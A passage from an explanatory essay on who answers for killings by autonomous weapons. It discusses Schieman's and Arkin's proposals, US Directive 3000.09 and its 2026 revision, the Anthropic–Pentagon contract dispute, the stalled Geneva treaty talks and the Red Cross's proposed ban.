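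On this view, commanders answer for their competence as well as for what they knew and intended. Schieman treats an autonomous weapon as a sophisticated tool, like the "smart" weapons that armies already use. A tool can't be blamed, so all the blame falls on the people who gave the weapon its task and should have known its limits.

This seems right for many past mistakes. Whoever sent the drone to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia can answer for the deaths there, even though software chose the target.

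But Green's superiors had plenty of warning. Suppose instead that nobody was careless, and a weapon passes every test its makers could reasonably think of, then attacks an ambulance because of an odd combination of light and paint. A soldier who knowingly fired at the ambulance would be to blame even if his officers were not, but here there is no soldier, so part of Sparrow's gap remains. It may not justify a ban, because people already accept that a well-maintained missile can fail and kill someone without anyone being at fault. The army can still investigate, compensate the victims' families and withdraw the weapon.

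Schieman also relies on the legal doctrine of command responsibility, which fits these weapons less well than he suggests. It makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. If a machine can't commit a crime, the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. Prosecutors could charge the commander over the decision to launch the weapon, but war crimes usually require something close to intent, so a commander who launched it carelessly could deserve blame without being criminally liable.

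Schieman foresees a world where many people share the blame for wrongful killings by machines, rather than one where nobody is responsible, and he finds this troubling. He expects shared blame because more capable weapons require more foresight from the people who use them. That foresight is easier in a narrow mission, so it is fairer to hold an officer responsible for what goes wrong there.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

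Arkin's answer to Sparrow is to settle who is responsible before the robot leaves. His responsibility advisor, the program that works alongside the ethical governor, takes the operator through several steps before a mission:

1. The operator confirms that he has had the right training, and accepts any changes to the stored laws of war since then.
2. He reads an explanation of every rule that could oblige the robot to fire, and ticks a box for each. The explanations cover how the robot establishes military necessity, identifies a target and decides what response is proportionate.
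3. He reads what ethicists concluded about similar missions in the past, and confirms that he has considered it.
4. He gives the final authorisation.

The people who write the rules of engagement, and those who translate them into code, also accept responsibility for that work. The robot can never override a prohibition by itself. If a person overrides one during the mission, the robot warns them of the consequences and they must accept responsibility.

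All this depends on the robot following the rules that the operator read. Arkin and colleagues therefore kept neural networks out of its ethical components and did not let it change its rules through learning during a mission. This partly answers Matthias, since an operator can inspect a written rule and predict what it will allow. But the robot also has to recognise its targets, and today its makers would almost certainly use a neural network for that. The operator could understand every rule and still be unable to predict when the robot would mistake a farmer for a combatant.

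Ticking a box also doesn't make it fair to blame the operator. In the simulated attack on the convoy, he would have ticked "Enemy convoys must be engaged", but there would have been no box about a taxi. If he should have expected traffic on that road, he was to blame whether or not he ticked anything. The record is still useful as evidence that he knew the rule. Arkin and colleagues accept that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

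In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026), Elke Schwarz argues that discussions of responsible military AI mostly ask whether a system complies with the law, although what is lawful is not always ethical. The word "responsibility" comes from the Latin for pledging something in return, so for her it means answering to other people and treating the people affected by force as humans rather than data points. The responsibility advisor illustrates her concern, since the operator answers to a program and never has to face anyone the robot might hurt.

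Schwarz would rather ask whether current choices are "likely to propel us into a more violent future". Legal tests miss this risk because a weapon could comply with the law in every attack and still make wars easier to start. But her question is mainly for governments, and it is little help to an officer deciding whether to switch on a sentry robot. He needs rules on whether he may use it at all, where he may use it and what he must decide himself.

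### What does American policy require?

The main American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, allows autonomous weapons but limits their domain and requires some human judgement. The department issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and the weapons must have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

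The directive does not require a person to approve each target. A commander could decide in the evening where to place a sentry robot and which rules it will follow, then be asleep when it fires. Whether that is an "appropriate" level of human judgement depends on who is likely to walk past the robot.

The limits on domain are more definite. US senator Ruben Gallego wrote in a letter to the defence secretary that the directive keeps the use of such weapons within a geographic area and ensures that people can stop them (Gallego, 2026). If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, it must break off or request input from the operator. This is close to bounded morality, but the limits are mostly physical. The man carrying an injured child past the sentry robot would be within the intended time and area, so these limits wouldn't stop the robot from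 shooting him.

Senior officials must also oversee how the department develops, tests and uses autonomous weapons, with some exceptions. However, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the reviews are.

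### How could testers measure ethical performance?

Testers can measure how often a weapon hits its target under realistic conditions, but it is harder to measure whether the weapon should have fired. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) to develop such measures. In December 2024 it announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. The contracts are for simulating military situations of increasing ethical difficulty and finding ways to measure how ready an autonomous system is for each, not for building weapons.

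For a robot at a checkpoint, the series might begin with a single car in daylight. The next scenario could be at night, and a later one could put children in the car after reports of a bomber who travels with a family. If the robot did well until the children appeared, its users would learn where its domain should end, which an average score would hide.

The testers would still need correct answers to score the robot against, and experts are least likely to agree on the answers in the hardest scenarios. MedEthEx had the same problem with refusals of treatment. Even good measures would not limit the use of a weapon unless a rule such as Directive 3000.09 set a minimum score for the weapon.

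### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells AI to an army can also write limits into the contract. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give up two such limits, which barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons.

According to Common Dreams, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to let the Pentagon use the company's technology however the Pentagon wanted. Otherwise, he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would effectively blacklist it for military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its product to the Pentagon's needs.

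In a statement shortly before the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes. That Friday, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

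If both statements were sincere, the two sides disagreed less about what the Pentagon should do than about who could restrict it. Anthropic's condition forbade a use of its model. Under the Pentagon's terms, only the law and the department's own policies would have restricted that use. Those policies allow autonomous weapons and can change.

The Pentagon reasonably worried that an unelected supplier with a veto might use it in the middle of a war. But Amodei's main claim about weapons was that the models made too many mistakes, which testing can assess. The written scenarios in WARBENCH gave his claim some support, since even the best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes broke the law.

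### A new directive?

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Mondaq, it orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that contracts must bar suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, so a company in Anthropic's position would have less power to enforce a limit after delivery.

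The memorandum also makes commanders at every level personally accountable for certain obligations. Those that Small Wars Journal lists alongside this provision are about censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, and they don't establish who answers when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong person.

Gallego warned that a hurried revision could weaken testing and lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked, among other things, whether anyone on the Pentagon's autonomous warfare staff works specifically on preventing civilian harm. The 90 days ended in early September. By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 text.

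Some senators want to put parts of the directive into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also stop AI from deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon, and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill doesn't define the requirement for human judgement, so it is as vague as in the directive. The duty to report incidents might do more for accountability, because Congress has to know about an attack before it can ask who was responsible.

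### What did the United Nations talks decide?

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

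At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led a push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 states as either supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one.

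The proposal became weaker as the week went on. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes as a supporter of a treaty and gives the changes in detail:

| Stage of the talks | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or perhaps "consider and formulate" a protocol or some other instrument |
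| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday morning | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", which might not be binding |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The final decision gives a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft a text. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. For now, the decision doesn't limit any weapon's domain, require a human to decide or forbid anything.

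Russia argued that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) names Israel as a third opponent.

Russia's legal point is partly correct. Existing law covers every weapon, so an army already breaks it by releasing among civilians a machine that can't tell them from fighters. But that law was written for people who judge an attack shortly before they make it. It doesn't specify how long before an attack a commander may make that judgement, or how large an area he may hand over to a machine. A new protocol could set those limits without banning anything.

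Another reason for American officials' caution is that some military leaders think the United States may have to develop these weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is an argument against giving them up alone, but it would be much weaker if a treaty also bound the competitors. Cheating would still be a worry, because a drone that needs a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other.

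Switzerland, which presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules.

### The Red Cross's proposed ban

The ICRC (2022) has urged states since 2015 to agree on limits for autonomous weapons. It recommends a different rule for each of three groups:

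| Weapons | Proposed rule | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Those whose effects the user can't sufficiently predict | Ban | Forbids the weapon |
| Those that target people | Ban | Forbids the weapon |
| All other autonomous weapons | Limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, plus requirements for human involvement | Limits the domain and keeps people involved |

The limits in the last row, which the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) discussed at a conference workshop, are much like Arkin's conditions. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could remain legal if it worked only at sea, for a short time, with a crew ready to switch it off.

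The ban on weapons that target people would rule out all three of Arkin's example missions (room clearing, countersniper work and guarding the Korean border strip), because in each one a machine identifies a person and may shoot. Arkin had supported a moratorium, but only until the technology was good enough, whereas this ban has no such condition.

The ICRC's reasons are partly legal. In a March paper, the ICRC (2026) points out that a person's status, unlike a tank's, can change rapidly just before a strike, for example when a fighter surrenders. It has also said that the ban would protect civilians and fighters who can no longer fight.

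Its ethical reason is that such weapons offend against humanity. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said the weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". This objection resembles Sparrow's argument from respect and would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

The proposal gained prominent support in 2026. In August, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (*UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, The Standard). The same month, Owuamanam (2026) argued in *The machines must not choose who dies*, on the ICRC's blog, that automated force would most harm those least able to build such weapons or resist them. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death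 decisions* (2026), published on the blog on December 3, urges states to revisit a specific ban on weapons that target people. It appeared less than two weeks after the Geneva conference dropped any mention of prohibitions.

The legal reason is more persuasive for now, because machines still can't reliably recognise surrender. If they became better at it than soldiers, a permanent ban could lead to more deaths, and its supporters would have only the ethical reason left.

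A more immediate weakness is that the ban depends on what a weapon targets, not on whom it kills. The drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people, but it was aiming at propane tanks, so a ban on weapons that target people would probably not have covered it. The ICRC's proposed limits on where armies may use autonomous weapons against objects would have mattered more in that case, and they may protect many civilians.

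The ICRC's March paper cites landmines as a precedent, because states first restricted mines that target people and later banned them completely. They agreed the ban in a 1997 treaty outside the Convention. Løvold thinks supporters of rules for autonomous weapons will now have to seek them outside the Convention too. They could then write a stricter text, since Russia and the United States would have no veto, but neither country would have to sign it. Neither joined the mine treaty, and five of Russia's neighbours have left it since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.
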